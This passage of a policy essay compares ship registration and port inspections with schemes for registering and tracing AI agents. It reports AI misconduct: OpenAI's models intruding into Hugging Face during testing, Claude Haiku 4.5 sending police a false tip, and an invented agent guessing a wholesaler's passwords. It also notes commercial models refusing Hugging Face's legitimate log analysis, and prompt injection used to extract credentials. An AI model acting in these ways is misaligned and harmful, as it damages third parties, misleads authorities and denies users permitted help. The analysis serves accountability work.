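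The database was not designed for agents, however. It would list an agent that screens job applicants but not one that shops for pumps, even though either could attack a wholesaler's website. Each entry also describes the product as sold, so the copies that different customers run would generally share one entry. Public authorities must register their own use of many high-risk systems, but private companies generally need not, so the database would often name an agent's supplier but not its operator.

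The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses, until December 2027 at the latest. The European Parliament and Council of the EU have since taken up an amending regulation meant to make the Act simpler to apply.

### Why anyone would register

A voluntary register has to give operators a reason to join. Estonia's would offer a safer way to delegate, and China's offers compatibility. Neither benefit would attract an operator who wants to stay hidden, and a victim could probably have found many of those who join even without the register. Arbel and colleagues conclude that voluntary adoption of A-corps won't be enough and that the law will have to require them.

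Compulsory registration would legally cover more operators, but a state can punish those who ignore it only if it can reach them. Even law-abiding companies would struggle to comply, because they cannot register agents they don't know about. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors knowing. A strict penalty would therefore fall on many careless but harmless firms, while an operator who rents a server under a false name would escape it.

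Conditional registration lies between these. Nobody has to register, but banks, hosts or websites turn away agents that have not. Blycha and colleagues favour this approach and advise organisations to admit only registered agents. It could work across borders, because a host in country C can ask a customer in country A for a registry entry without help from A's police. But the host has to be willing to ask, and a website has to be able to tell that its visitor is an agent. Some agents already on sale look like ordinary browsers. The scheme will put honest operators at a disadvantage if registered agents face extra checks while disguised ones get straight in.

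All of these schemes reduce privacy. Under a voluntary scheme, people can at least decide whether the benefits justify the loss. But if an agent shows the same permanent code everywhere, a pharmacy and a bank could compare records and find that they serve the same person. Conditional registration makes this matching harder to avoid once important services require a code, and it may leave the records with private companies. Compulsory registration would give the state a list of everyone who uses an agent, including people who use one to look for a divorce lawyer or contact a journalist.

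Car number plates offer a partial solution, because anyone can read a plate but only certain people can look up the owner. A register of agents could likewise confirm to anyone that an entry is valid, but release the operator's name only on a court order. This would protect ordinary users but slow down foreign victims. The wholesaler in D would have to persuade a court in A to release the name, and A might refuse. States could agree in advance to answer such requests within a few days when the victim can show serious damage.

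The loss of privacy from registration is easiest to justify for agents that can move money or alter other people's systems. Requiring registration only for those agents would probably give the most benefit for the privacy lost. An agent that only summarises its owner's email, for example, would be exempt.

### Would registries compete for agents?

Ship registries compete because they earn fees from shipowners, who can switch registries. Operators could probably move an AI agent's registration even more easily, since they would have no mortgages or crew contracts to rearrange. No market in agent registration exists yet, so the closest evidence comes from laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). DAOs are groups that manage their money and rules through programs on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger), and their members usually vote with digital tokens.

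Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that let a DAO register as a limited liability company. Tennessee and the Marshall Islands followed in 2022. Wyoming's law requires a DAO to publish an identifier for the program that helps run it, and to keep a registered agent in the state, a person or firm that accepts legal papers. The register lists a legal entity and points to its software, much as an A-corp register might. In the Marshall Islands, a private company called MIDAO helps DAOs register, and another private company runs the ship registry.

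DAOs had a strong reason to register. Without a legal form, their members risked personal liability for the organisation's debts, and registration offered protection from such claims. In 2023 a federal court in California let victims of a theft from the bZx DAO pursue a claim against its token holders as if they were business partners.

The other two copied Wyoming quickly, which suggests that small jurisdictions will compete to register organisations run by software. It does not show that their standards will fall, because the laws gave a legal form to groups that had lacked one and so are hard to compare with a registry that relaxes existing rules to attract business. The laws also do not show how operators of AI agents would behave. An operator can already get limited liability from an ordinary company, so a registry would need to offer something else, such as secrecy or low fees. A DAO's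 programs also mostly carry out rules that its members have chosen, whereas an AI agent chooses many of its own steps.

Estonia has attracted foreigners to a register before. Its e-Residency programme, which Liina Vahtras, the minister behind the agent code, used to lead, gives people abroad an Estonian digital identity they can use to set up and run an Estonian company. The current bill is far more modest, but if Estonia later opened agent codes to companies and e-residents, it could have something like an open ship registry. China is competing differently, by trying to spread its standards. It has published them in English, plans Russian and Arabic versions, and intends to promote them in South-East Asia and elsewhere.

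The harm from competition between registries will depend on who has to accept their entries. After the 1958 conference deleted the clause on recognition, states could not reject a ship's flag merely because the ship had a weak link to the flag state. No general treaty obliges a bank, a host or a government to accept a foreign register of AI agents, so they can accept entries from a registry that checks operators' identities and reject those from one that sells codes to anyone who pays. A registry would then need a good reputation to attract customers. Governments would lose this advantage if they negotiated a treaty that made recognition automatic.

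## How can an agent's action be traced to someone who must answer for it?

A register helps a victim only if some clue leads to an entry in it. Ships provide two such clues, a permanent number and a radio signal. Engineers are now designing counterparts for AI agents. An agent has no hull to carry a number, but it can sign its messages, which a ship's radio cannot do.

### What a ship's number and signal prove

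Owners can easily change a ship's name and flag, so in 1987 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) introduced a seven-digit number that a ship keeps for life. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, made the IMO number compulsory in 1996 for passenger ships of at least 100 gross tons and cargo ships of at least 300. Ships must now also carry it as a permanent marking. The last digit is calculated from the other six, which can catch typing errors, but a forger can work out a valid number in seconds or copy one from a scrapped ship.

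An inspector can use the IMO number on a ship's hull to look up its earlier names, flags and registered owners, but not who really controls it. The *Erika* had an IMO number when it sank in 1999, but shell companies hid its owner at first. Since 2009 registered owners and managing companies have also needed permanent numbers, but a shell company can get one too.

The radio signal comes from the automatic identification system (AIS), which SOLAS has required on most large ships since the end of 2004. A ship under way broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed every few seconds. The system was meant to prevent collisions, but shore stations and satellites also record the signals, so a coastguard that finds an oil slick can check which ships passed through the area. But AIS messages carry no proof of origin. A crew can enter another ship's identity or switch the transmitter off, and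 crews in the shadow fleet do both. An inspector in port can still compare the signal with the number on the hull.

### Where the idea of agent IDs came from

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system an ID. The ID would contain a unique identifier and a set of attributes, such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, and links to any instances that started this one or were started by it. They compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the maintenance history of a particular Boeing 747.

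A register is best organized by operator, but an investigation has to start from the instance of the agent that accessed the victim's computers. Existing codes are poor substitutes for an instance identifier. For example, an API token, a code that software presents to an online service, usually identifies a user or device only to that service, so it can't be used to trace an instance across services.

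Chan and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps through different AI companies, and each calls its own victims. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID alongside the call. Police take those IDs to the AI companies, with a warrant for the logs if necessary, and follow the links from sub-agent to parent until they reach the user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could instead ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' addresses, so the IDs might only save time. Across borders, that time could determine whether police find the user, because a host may delete its records before a foreign request arrives.

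An agent's ID need not contain anyone's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate process called identity binding, which checks who a person or company is and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. The link can stay hidden from everyone except, say, a court. It can also include other parties, such as an insurer that has agreed to take responsibility for some of the agent's actions.

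### From a request to a name

Much of the technical work in 2026 took place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The most complete proposal is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a July draft by engineers at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. It mostly combines existing standards and covers every step of tracing an agent's action except the legal one.

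The agent receives an identifier, which looks like a web address and is unique within a "trust domain", such as one company's systems. Anybody could copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a pair of cryptographic keys. The software around the model signs each request with a private key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the sender controlled the private key and that nobody altered the signed parts of the request on the way. The credentials should expire quickly, so a thief gets little use from them. The draft forbids giving them to the language model, because an attacker could plant text that tricks the model into revealing them.

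The signature identifies the agent but not the person behind it. To link the two, the draft uses OAuth, the technology that lets people connect an app to their calendar without sharing their password. The user approves the agent's request, and a server issues an access token with one field for the agent and another for the user or system it acts for. This delegation record may contain only an account number, in which case police must ask whoever issued the account for a name. An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, and that token names no separate user or system.

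Even the field that identifies the agent in a token can be ambiguous. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers at the IETF's November meeting discussed how OAuth has often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one instance of it. A token that named only a popular shopping agent, and not the instance that acted, would leave police with thousands of customers who could have been using it.

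Kasselman and colleagues want each log record to include at least the agent, the user or system it was acting for, what it tried to do, whether it was allowed to, and when. Each record also needs a reference code so that investigators can match it with other organisations' logs. The records must show any tampering, but each organisation decides how long to keep them. In a typical case, the recipient would have the request, the host would have the customer's account and the times the instance ran, and the developer might have the instructions the model received and its replies.

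Finally, somebody has to compel these companies to hand over their logs. A single court can do so if the companies are all in one country. If they aren't, the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets one member state ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days, so that it isn't deleted while the first state prepares a formal request. This works only if both states have joined the convention.

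None of this is yet a standard for agents. An IETF working group on software identities has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and continues the work under another title. Work on linking the logs is at an earlier stage. The November meeting included an exploratory session on tracing delegation, but the IETF agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions. The US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that US agencies had no unified system for identifying agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

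Companies also have a practical reason for not identifying their agents individually. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, explains that the employee who starts an agent usually isn't authorised to create its credentials. Companies therefore let all their agents share one credential, and the services they use can't tell which agent did what. Carleton is an engineer at Anthropic, but the draft is exploratory and doesn't represent Anthropic's position. It proposes that the platform hosting the agents vouch for each one under a permanent identifier that it never reuses. Other services would accept a new agent on first contact if they already trusted its company's section of the platform.

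This approach is sensible because a platform usually knows its paying customers and can give each agent an identifier without extra work for the employee. But it also means a careless or dishonest platform could undermine every trace that passes through it.

### Identifiers without a central issuer

Companies in rival countries may not trust the same issuers, a problem that decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are meant to avoid. Anyone can create a DID from a public key and prove control of it by signing with the private key. A blockchain usually stores the public record. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that a central registrar is a poor fit for agents that people can copy or retire in moments on platforms that do not trust each other.

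The framework adds three things to the decentralized identifier (DID): a fingerprint of the model, a record of how the agent normally behaves, and a signed, time-limited delegation from a human. The first two should reveal whether someone has secretly swapped the model. The delegation is meant to stop owners from disowning an agent after it causes trouble.

A DID by itself proves only that the same key is in use again. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models at almost no cost, so one person could appear as a thousand unrelated agents. Someone must therefore still check the identity of the human behind an agent, which the framework leaves to existing login and identity systems. It also does not cover the theft of employees' credentials, an obvious way to forge a delegation. DIDs might make it easier to read country C's credentials in country D, but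 a valid signature would be of little use to the wholesaler if the key's holder is unknown.

### Tracing the pump reseller's agent

Suppose the host in C uses a system like the one in the IETF draft. At 2:14 a.m. the wholesaler's server in D receives the first password attempt. The agent's software signs all its requests automatically, so the wholesaler's log contains a valid signature, the agent's identifier and a delegation record naming the host's customer 4471.

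Police in D ask C to preserve the records, and a court in C then orders the host to identify the customer. The host names the pump reseller in A and confirms that its agent was running at the time. The developer in B still has the reseller's instructions, which mention cheap pumps but not passwords. A court could use those instructions to tell a careless operator from one that ordered a break-in.

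The trace could fail at any of these points:

| Link | If it is missing | If it is forged or stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and signature | The wholesaler has only the host's internet addresses | The signature points to another company's agent |
| Delegation record | Police know which agent acted, but not for whom | The record names someone who never authorised the agent |
| Logs | Police cannot match the request to a customer or to the instructions behind it | Altered times may match the attack to the wrong customer |
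| Legal order | The host keeps the reseller's name to itself | The host gives a customer's details to an impostor |

Missing evidence of who ran an agent harms the wholesaler, and forged evidence can also harm a bystander. If a thief had signed the request with the reseller's stolen key, the signature would be valid and would lead police to the reseller. Chan and colleagues warn that IDs should not be the only evidence in an investigation, because an innocent user may lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed. Separate logs offer some protection. If the host's records show that the reseller had no agent running at 2:14, the signed request probably came from somewhere else.

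### Two traces in 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole operation to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew the source of the intrusion, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

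Hugging Face knew a good deal about what the agents had done. The agents had carried out many thousands of actions from short-lived virtual computers, while the system directing them moved between public online services. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the company's explanation that when it tried to analyse the logs, commercial AI models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It analysed them with an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

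Hugging Face had detailed evidence of the intrusion, but the public attribution came from OpenAI, which said on 21 July that its models were responsible and that it had been testing them internally. OpenAI later contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page follow-up report, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face could have identified whom to call on the first day from a signature in OpenAI's name, provided that the agents could not send unsigned requests.

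OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident. Booth explains that the relevant California and New York laws require a report only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The wholesaler's $2 million loss would be far too small to count.

The second case went unreported for much longer. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. Detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. Anthropic described such incidents that month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

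Better logs at the police department would probably not have helped much, because nobody investigates every piece of spam. An agent identifier on the tip might have helped, but tip lines have good reason to accept messages from people who won't give their names. To ask only agents to identify themselves, a tip line would need a way to tell them from people.

In both cases the operator was also the developer, with the staff to investigate and a reputation to protect. A two-person pump business probably wouldn't study its agent's logs or tell a wholesaler abroad that its agent was responsible. Most victims will need a trace that starts from their own evidence, and neither case shows that such a trace would have worked.

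### Criminals, privacy and borrowed credentials

Identifiers are most useful for operators who aren't criminals and would leave ordinary security software switched on. The pump reseller is one, and so are OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which set out to harm the organisations their models affected. Criminals won't identify themselves, and Chan and colleagues accept that users can avoid IDs by running their own agents or choosing a company that does not issue them. Identifiers may still help a little against criminals, because unsigned requests will look more suspicious once most honest agents sign theirs.

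A valid identity doesn't make an agent safe. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, points out that the web's new identity systems will let a website identify who is visiting, but not determine whether to let them in. The reseller's agent would have had valid credentials throughout the attack. Tracing mostly helps after the damage is done, and it deters only operators who expect someone to pursue them.

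Privacy is a harder problem, because investigators and advertisers want the same stable identifiers. Flanagan describes someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. No single company needs all of that information, but a permanent identifier would let several companies combine what they know about the person.

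One solution is to give the agent a different identifier for each website and let only the issuer know which identifiers belong to the same agent. Websites could still report misbehavior to the issuer, which would notice if several complaints concerned the same agent. Kasselman and colleagues recommend similar precautions, including issuing tokens that work for only one recipient and keeping users' identities from unrelated services. The issuer would still hold a list that hackers want to steal, and Chan and colleagues worry that an overreaching government could demand it. Deleting records sooner would limit the damage. An issuer could delete the record of a restaurant booking after a few weeks but keep records of large payments for years, as banks already do.

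Stolen credentials are partly a technical problem. Short expiry times help, and special hardware can make a private key very difficult to copy. However, an intruder inside the operator's network may be able to use the key without copying it.

Technology can do much less about lending, because a borrowed credential is genuine. Chan and colleagues compare lending to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, which is also hard to detect. They expect some users to refuse to lend because a borrower could ruin their reputation. If the law also held lenders responsible, police could at least question someone who knew the borrower. Such liability would work poorly against a lender with no money or reputation to lose, just as Ghana's fines on the trawlers never reached the Chinese company behind them.

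## How did ports come to enforce rules that flag states neglected, and did it work?

States have little power over neglected foreign ships on the high seas, but much more once the ships enter their ports. Since 1982, groups of states have used this power together through port state control, inspecting foreign ships and detaining the unsafe ones. Researchers can test how well this works using decades of inspection records.

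### Why a port can act

A port is part of a state's territory, so a foreign ship that enters voluntarily comes under that state's enforcement jurisdiction. Ryngaert and Ringbom's *Introduction* (2016) to a journal issue on port state jurisdiction explains that foreign ships normally have no right to enter a port. The state may therefore set conditions for entry.

The port state still needs a legal ground for the rule it enforces. Finding one is easy for a cracked hull or a broken fire pump, because the fault is still there when the ship reaches port. It is harder for something that ended before the ship arrived, such as dumping oil in mid-ocean. A state can also justify refusing entry more easily than imposing a fine, because the ship had no right to enter. Ryngaert and Ringbom call this a paradox, since a refusal by several states together usually hurts the owner more than a fine does.

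The main shipping treaties let port officials check a ship's certificates, inspect the ship if something looks wrong, and hold it until it is safe to sail. Most also contain a "no more favourable treatment" clause, which means inspectors in a member's port hold ships from non-member countries to the same standards as everyone else's. An owner who trades with members of SOLAS, the safety treaty, therefore gains little by choosing a flag state that hasn't joined.

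### From the *Amoco Cadiz* to nine regional agreements

Eight North Sea states signed the first memorandum on port inspections in The Hague in 1978 (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010, *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*). The memorandum mainly concerned crews' living and working conditions. In March of that year, the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* lost its steering and ran aground off Brittany, spilling about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil. France had no say in how Liberia supervised the ship, even though the oil polluted the French coast.

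The public outcry pushed European governments to cover safety and pollution as well. In January 1982, 14 of them signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU). It now has 27 active members, including Canada, and Russia has been suspended since May 2022. Other regions copied the arrangement, and nine such agreements now cover almost all maritime countries. The US Coast Guard runs its own inspections.

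The Paris MoU is an agreement between maritime authorities, not a treaty, though EU law makes the inspections compulsory for EU members. The risk that a strict port will lose ships to a more relaxed one nearby is much smaller when ports across the region apply the same rules.

### From risk score to ban

Inspectors cannot board every ship, so they use a shared database to help choose which ones to inspect. The Paris MoU scores each ship on its type, age and flag, the records of its classification society and of the company that runs it, and the ship's own faults and detentions over the past 36 months. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months and low-risk ships only every two or three years, so a good record saves the owner time.

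The inspector starts with the certificates and a walk around the ship, and looks more closely if either gives reason for doubt. The inspector records each breach in the database as a "deficiency". For a minor one, the inspector sets a deadline for repair. If a deficiency is serious, such as a fire pump that doesn't work, the inspector detains the ship until the owner has fixed the problem. If the port has no suitable repair yard, the inspector may let the ship sail to one elsewhere.

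The last step is a ban from every port in the region. According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its members banned ships 45 times from 2023 to 2025. In 33 cases the ship had been detained several times, in 11 it had not gone to the agreed repair yard, and in one it had left while under detention.

In 2025 members carried out 16,474 inspections and found at least one deficiency in 60% of them. They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18% of inspections, and issued 19 bans. Inspectors also check how owners treat their crews, since poor treatment was the trade unions' main complaint about flags of convenience. In a three-month campaign on wages and employment contracts in 2024, they detained 30 of 3,863 ships over these matters.

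Ports in other regions also inspect many ships. *The Inspection Iceberg*, by RightShip, which vets ships for their customers, counts more than 77,400 inspections worldwide in 2025. Inspectors detained the ship in 3.6% of these inspections, for an average of 5.6 days.

### The white, grey and black lists

The Paris MoU also grades flag states. Its method starts from the assumption that inspectors may reasonably detain 7% of a flag's ships, then allows a margin for luck. For a flag with N inspections over three years, the two limits are:

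- Upper limit: 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)
- Lower limit: 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list, and those in between are grey. Panama had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives an upper limit of 433 detentions and a lower limit of 369. Its ships had 338 detentions, so Panama is on the white list. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, against an upper limit of 15, and has the worst score. The current lists contain 40 white, 19 grey and 10 black flags.

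Small fleets find it harder to get onto the white list. Morocco is on the grey list after one detention in 43 inspections, a lower rate than Panama's, because 43 inspections are too few to show with confidence that its true rate is below 7%. A large fleet can be on the white list with a detention rate well above the regional average, which has stayed close to 4%. Panama's rate was 5.9% over the three years.

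A flag's grade affects the risk score of every ship that flies it, so a registry with a poor grade becomes less attractive to owners who want quick port calls. This gives registries a commercial reason to reject bad ships, as Panama does with its age limits for new entries.

### When neglect is cheaper than repair

Whether an inspection regime changes an owner's behaviour depends partly on the cost of repairs, the chance of detention and the cost of being detained. In an invented example, an owner can fix a ship's fire pumps now for $80,000 or leave them. The ship has a 50% chance of being inspected this year, and an inspector has a 50% chance of finding the fault and detaining the ship, so the chance of detention is 25%. Detention would cost the owner six days' income at $20,000 a day, and the owner would still have to pay for the repair, for a total of $200,000.

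The expected cost of neglect is 25% of $200,000, or $50,000. An owner who cares only about money and ignores the risk of fire will leave the pumps as they are. Each of the other rows in the table changes one thing.

| Situation | Cost of repair now | Chance of detention | Total cost if detained | Expected cost of neglect | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ship | $80,000 | 25% | $200,000 | $50,000 | Neglect |
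| High-risk ship, certain to face inspection | $80,000 | 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 | Repair |
| Detention also loses the owner a $200,000 contract | $80,000 | 25% | $400,000 | $100,000 | Repair |
| Cheaper repair | $30,000 | 25% | $150,000 | $37,500 | Repair |

A port can therefore give owners more reason to comply without inspecting every ship more often. It can focus its inspections on ships that are likely to be substandard, or publish its detentions so that customers avoid the owners of detained ships. Governments can also make compliance cheaper.

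In a shipping boom, each day in detention costs an owner more in lost income, but so does each day spent voluntarily in a repair yard. *On ship Detentions* (2023) found that detentions rise when the shipping business is doing well. It suggests that owners may be gambling on inspectors missing faults while earnings are high, or that inspectors may have become stricter.

The same ambiguity makes trends in detention hard to interpret. The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* reports that detentions have risen about 70% in five years, based on a paper by Survitec, a supplier of safety equipment. But a five-year comparison starts around the pandemic, when inspections were unusual. The detention rate in the Paris region was 2.9% in 2020 but 3.9% in 2017, not far below today's level. The Paris MoU has found no particular type of fault that explains the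 recent increase.

### Do inspections prevent accidents?

The simplest test is whether a ship does better at its next inspection. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) examined 874 repeat inspections in Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and found that the number of deficiencies fell by 63%. Part of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because an unusually bad result is partly chance and the ship tends to do better next time. The worst ships may also have been scrapped or moved to another region, and so dropped out of the comparison.

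The same three researchers later studied 42,071 inspections around the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2009, with less encouraging results. A ship with a fire-safety deficiency at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one at the next, and the figure for structural faults was 16 points. The pattern was much weaker for certificate and management faults, which usually cost less to correct. Mejia and colleagues also found that ships over 25 years old were especially likely to have recurring fire-safety or navigation problems. Inspections seem to get many faults fixed without making badly run ships well run.

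Fewer deficiencies matter mainly if they lead to fewer accidents. In *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011) combined data on more than half a million ship arrivals with insurance values for five types of ship. They estimated that an inspection saved $70,000 to $190,000 on average, depending on the type of ship, but the medians were only $20,000 to $45,000. Savings were higher for older and larger ships.

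Knapp later extended the method to the world fleet in *Quantification and Analysis of Risk Exposure in the Maritime Industry* (2021). Knapp used a model based on 721,767 observations of ships, including 27,809 incidents, to compare each ship's chance of an incident with and without an inspection in the previous year. Knapp estimated that inspections prevent losses equal to 25% to 40% of the fleet's total risk exposure, or $3.9 billion to $7.2 billion a year.

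That is a large effect, but the model's details give some reason for caution. Ships inspected nine to twelve months earlier were clearly safer, but those inspected one to two months earlier were not. If the benefit came only from repairs, it should be strongest soon after the inspection, before other parts wear out. Inspectors may be choosing ships that are already getting worse, which would make a recent inspection partly a sign of a bad ship.

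This selection problem affects all such studies. Inspectors target risky ships, which would have more accidents than others even if inspections worked well. A simple comparison with uninspected ships therefore makes inspections look less useful than they are. Statistical models can adjust for age, flag and past faults, but not for everything an inspector notices from the quay. Comparisons also miss deterrence, because fear of inspection can lead an owner to repair a ship that no inspector ever boards. Studies that follow one ship from inspection to inspection, by contrast, make inspections look more useful than they are, for the reasons that apply to the Swedish figures.

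The Asia-Pacific agreement, the Tokyo MoU, cites a falling accident rate that correlates strongly with its detention rate, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. This is weaker evidence than Knapp's, since better navigation equipment and newer ships could also have reduced accidents. Ports could measure the effect of inspections much more clearly by inspecting some ships at random and comparing their later accidents with those of similar ships that were not inspected.

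Inspections probably prevent accidents, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) studied over 400,000 ship arrivals and found considerable room to prevent more accidents if ports gave more weight to accident risk when choosing which ships to inspect. Inspectors have traditionally looked for ships they are likely to detain, which are not always the ones most likely to sink or spill oil.

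### Changing flags to avoid inspectors

A ship's flag affects its risk score, so an owner can try to improve the score by changing flags. In *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?*, Cariou and Wolff tested this with six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships. They found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and classification society, and that ships that had changed before were more likely to change again.

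The *Pan Jasmine*, a bulk carrier under the Panamanian flag, shows how quickly an owner can change a ship's flag and name. In 2021 inspectors in New Orleans found wood-boring insects in its packing timber and expelled the ship from US waters. Within months it had a new flag and a new name, *Ethra Gold*. Global Financial Integrity, a research group that studies illicit finance, believes this in effect erased the ship's record for port authorities. That is probably too pessimistic for a port that looks up earlier inspections by IMO number, but a new flag can still improve the part of the ship's risk score that depends on the registry.

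Registries also respond to inspections. *Flagging Standards* (DeSombre, 2006) calls the overall result a "race to the middle". Competition for owners pulls standards down, but a low-standard flag loses much of its appeal when ports, unions and trading partners shut its ships out. This fits the Paris lists, where the big open registries are on the white list and several small registries that accept neglected ships are on the black list. Port inspections thus restored some of the pressure on flag states that the 1958 conference had removed.

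### How to punish a false logbook

An illegal discharge at sea is harder for a port state to punish than a broken pump, because the discharge is over by the time the ship arrives. Article 218 of the Law of the Sea Convention lets port states prosecute illegal discharges on the high seas. If the discharge happened in another country's waters, the port state usually needs a request from that country, the flag state or a country that suffered the pollution.

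The United States, which has not joined the convention, instead prosecutes the falsification of ships' records. Ships must keep an Oil Record Book that shows what the crew did with oily waste. Ian Ralby, a maritime consultant, explains in Diplomatic Courier (2026) that American law treats a foreign ship entering the country as automatically presenting this book to the Coast Guard. If the crew has falsified it to hide dumping, the ship has brought a false statement into American territory, where courts can punish the offense.

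The penalties can be large. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to plead guilty and pay $40 million after engineers on the *Caribbean Princess* dumped oily waste off England and covered it up. A newly hired engineer had reported them. Inspectors often depend on such tips because a well-forged record book looks the same as an accurate one. American law lets courts give informants up to half of some fines.

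Ralby wants coastal states to use the AIS radio signal in a similar way, by making it an offence under their own law to switch it off or falsify it without good reason. A state could also apply this approach to AI agents, for example by requiring companies that sell them to its residents to keep logs and give its regulator accurate copies on request. Even if the state could not punish what an agent did abroad, it could punish a company for handing over a false log at home. The penalty would work only if the company had staff or assets in that state.

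### A second trial with fishing boats

Port inspection schemes for merchant ships generally exclude fishing vessels, and the Paris MoU is only now exploring whether to include them. A separate treaty, the Agreement on Port State Measures, uses port controls to fight illegal fishing. It was adopted in November 2009 and took effect in June 2016. A foreign fishing vessel must ask permission before it enters a member's port and give details of its catch and licences. If the port state has sufficient proof of illegal fishing, it must either refuse entry or admit the vessel only to inspect it and take action. The port state must also stop the vessel from landing its fish.

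Refusing to let a vessel land its catch is a fitting penalty for illegal fishing, since the catch is worth little if the owner cannot land it. But the treaty's effect is much less certain than the effect of merchant-ship inspections. Researchers can count accidents from insurance claims, but nobody has a reliable record of illegal catches. An owner may also avoid the penalty by sending the vessel to a port outside the treaty, or by transferring the fish at sea to a cargo ship that mixes it with a legal catch.

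Fishing vessels are also harder to track. *Flags for Sale* describes how their owners hide behind shell companies and repeatedly change a vessel's flag, often along with its name. The treaty covers only foreign vessels. The Chinese-controlled trawlers off Ghana flew Ghana's flag, so the treaty would not have applied when they landed fish there.

### How well ports meet the four conditions

Most merchant ships that break the rules still have to use a port, and inspection agreements cover most of the coasts where they can unload. But the exceptions are becoming more important. The Paris MoU warns that some substandard ships now sail through its members' waters without calling at their ports, so its inspectors never board them.

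Inspectors can usually recognise a bad ship once it arrives. They have its permanent identification number and past inspection results, and they can test equipment such as the fire pump themselves. Direct testing matters most because it doesn't depend on the owner's or flag state's records. Fraudulent certificates and false flags are a growing problem, but inspectors can still find a cracked hull by examining it.

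A port state has the power to refuse a ship, and usually has good reasons to do so. An unsafe ship puts its coast at risk, and its own shipowners don't want to compete with foreigners who save money on safety. But ports also want trade, so it helps that their neighbours follow the same rules. Where neighbours are less strict, an owner may unload there and send the cargo on by road.

The cost of refusal is the least certain of the four. A few days' detention may cost less than years of proper maintenance, especially if inspection is unlikely. A regional ban costs far more because it closes the ports of 27 countries, but an owner can avoid one for a long time by fixing just enough to satisfy each inspector.

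## Who could turn an AI agent away, as a port turns away a ship?

An AI agent usually depends on several businesses that could cut it off. A developer serves its model, a host supplies its computers, and a payment network moves its operator's money. The agent also acts on other people's websites, and it may reach its users through a phone or an app store. Any of these could turn away an agent as a port turns away a ship, if it meets the four conditions for a chokepoint.

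### Developers can stop every copy at once

Most commercial agents contact the model developer's computers each time they need the model to choose the next step. If the developer closes an operator's account, all of that operator's agents lose the model at once, wherever they are hosted, whereas a court that arrests one instance stops only that instance. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined depended on models from three American companies, so a refusal by one of them would take effect in most of the world without any foreign court's help.

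The developer also sees more than other gatekeepers, because it receives the agent's instructions and produces the replies. In the invented case, the developer in B could have noticed a plan to guess passwords in the model's replies before the wholesaler received the first attempt. Misuse is harder to recognise when an operator splits a job into steps that look harmless separately. Honest security work can also look like an attack, which is why commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the logs of its own break-in. Some customers also supply the developer's models to others. HubSpot's customers, for example, reach OpenAI's models through HubSpot, so closing HubSpot's account over one bad agent would cut them all off.

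Two gaps are more serious. First, an operator can avoid the developer by running a model with open weights, such as Kimi K2.5. Such a model may be less capable than the best commercial models, but guessing passwords doesn't require the best model. Second, the developer may be the violator. OpenAI was testing its own models when they broke into Hugging Face, so no outside supplier could withhold them.

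### Hosts know the customer but not the job

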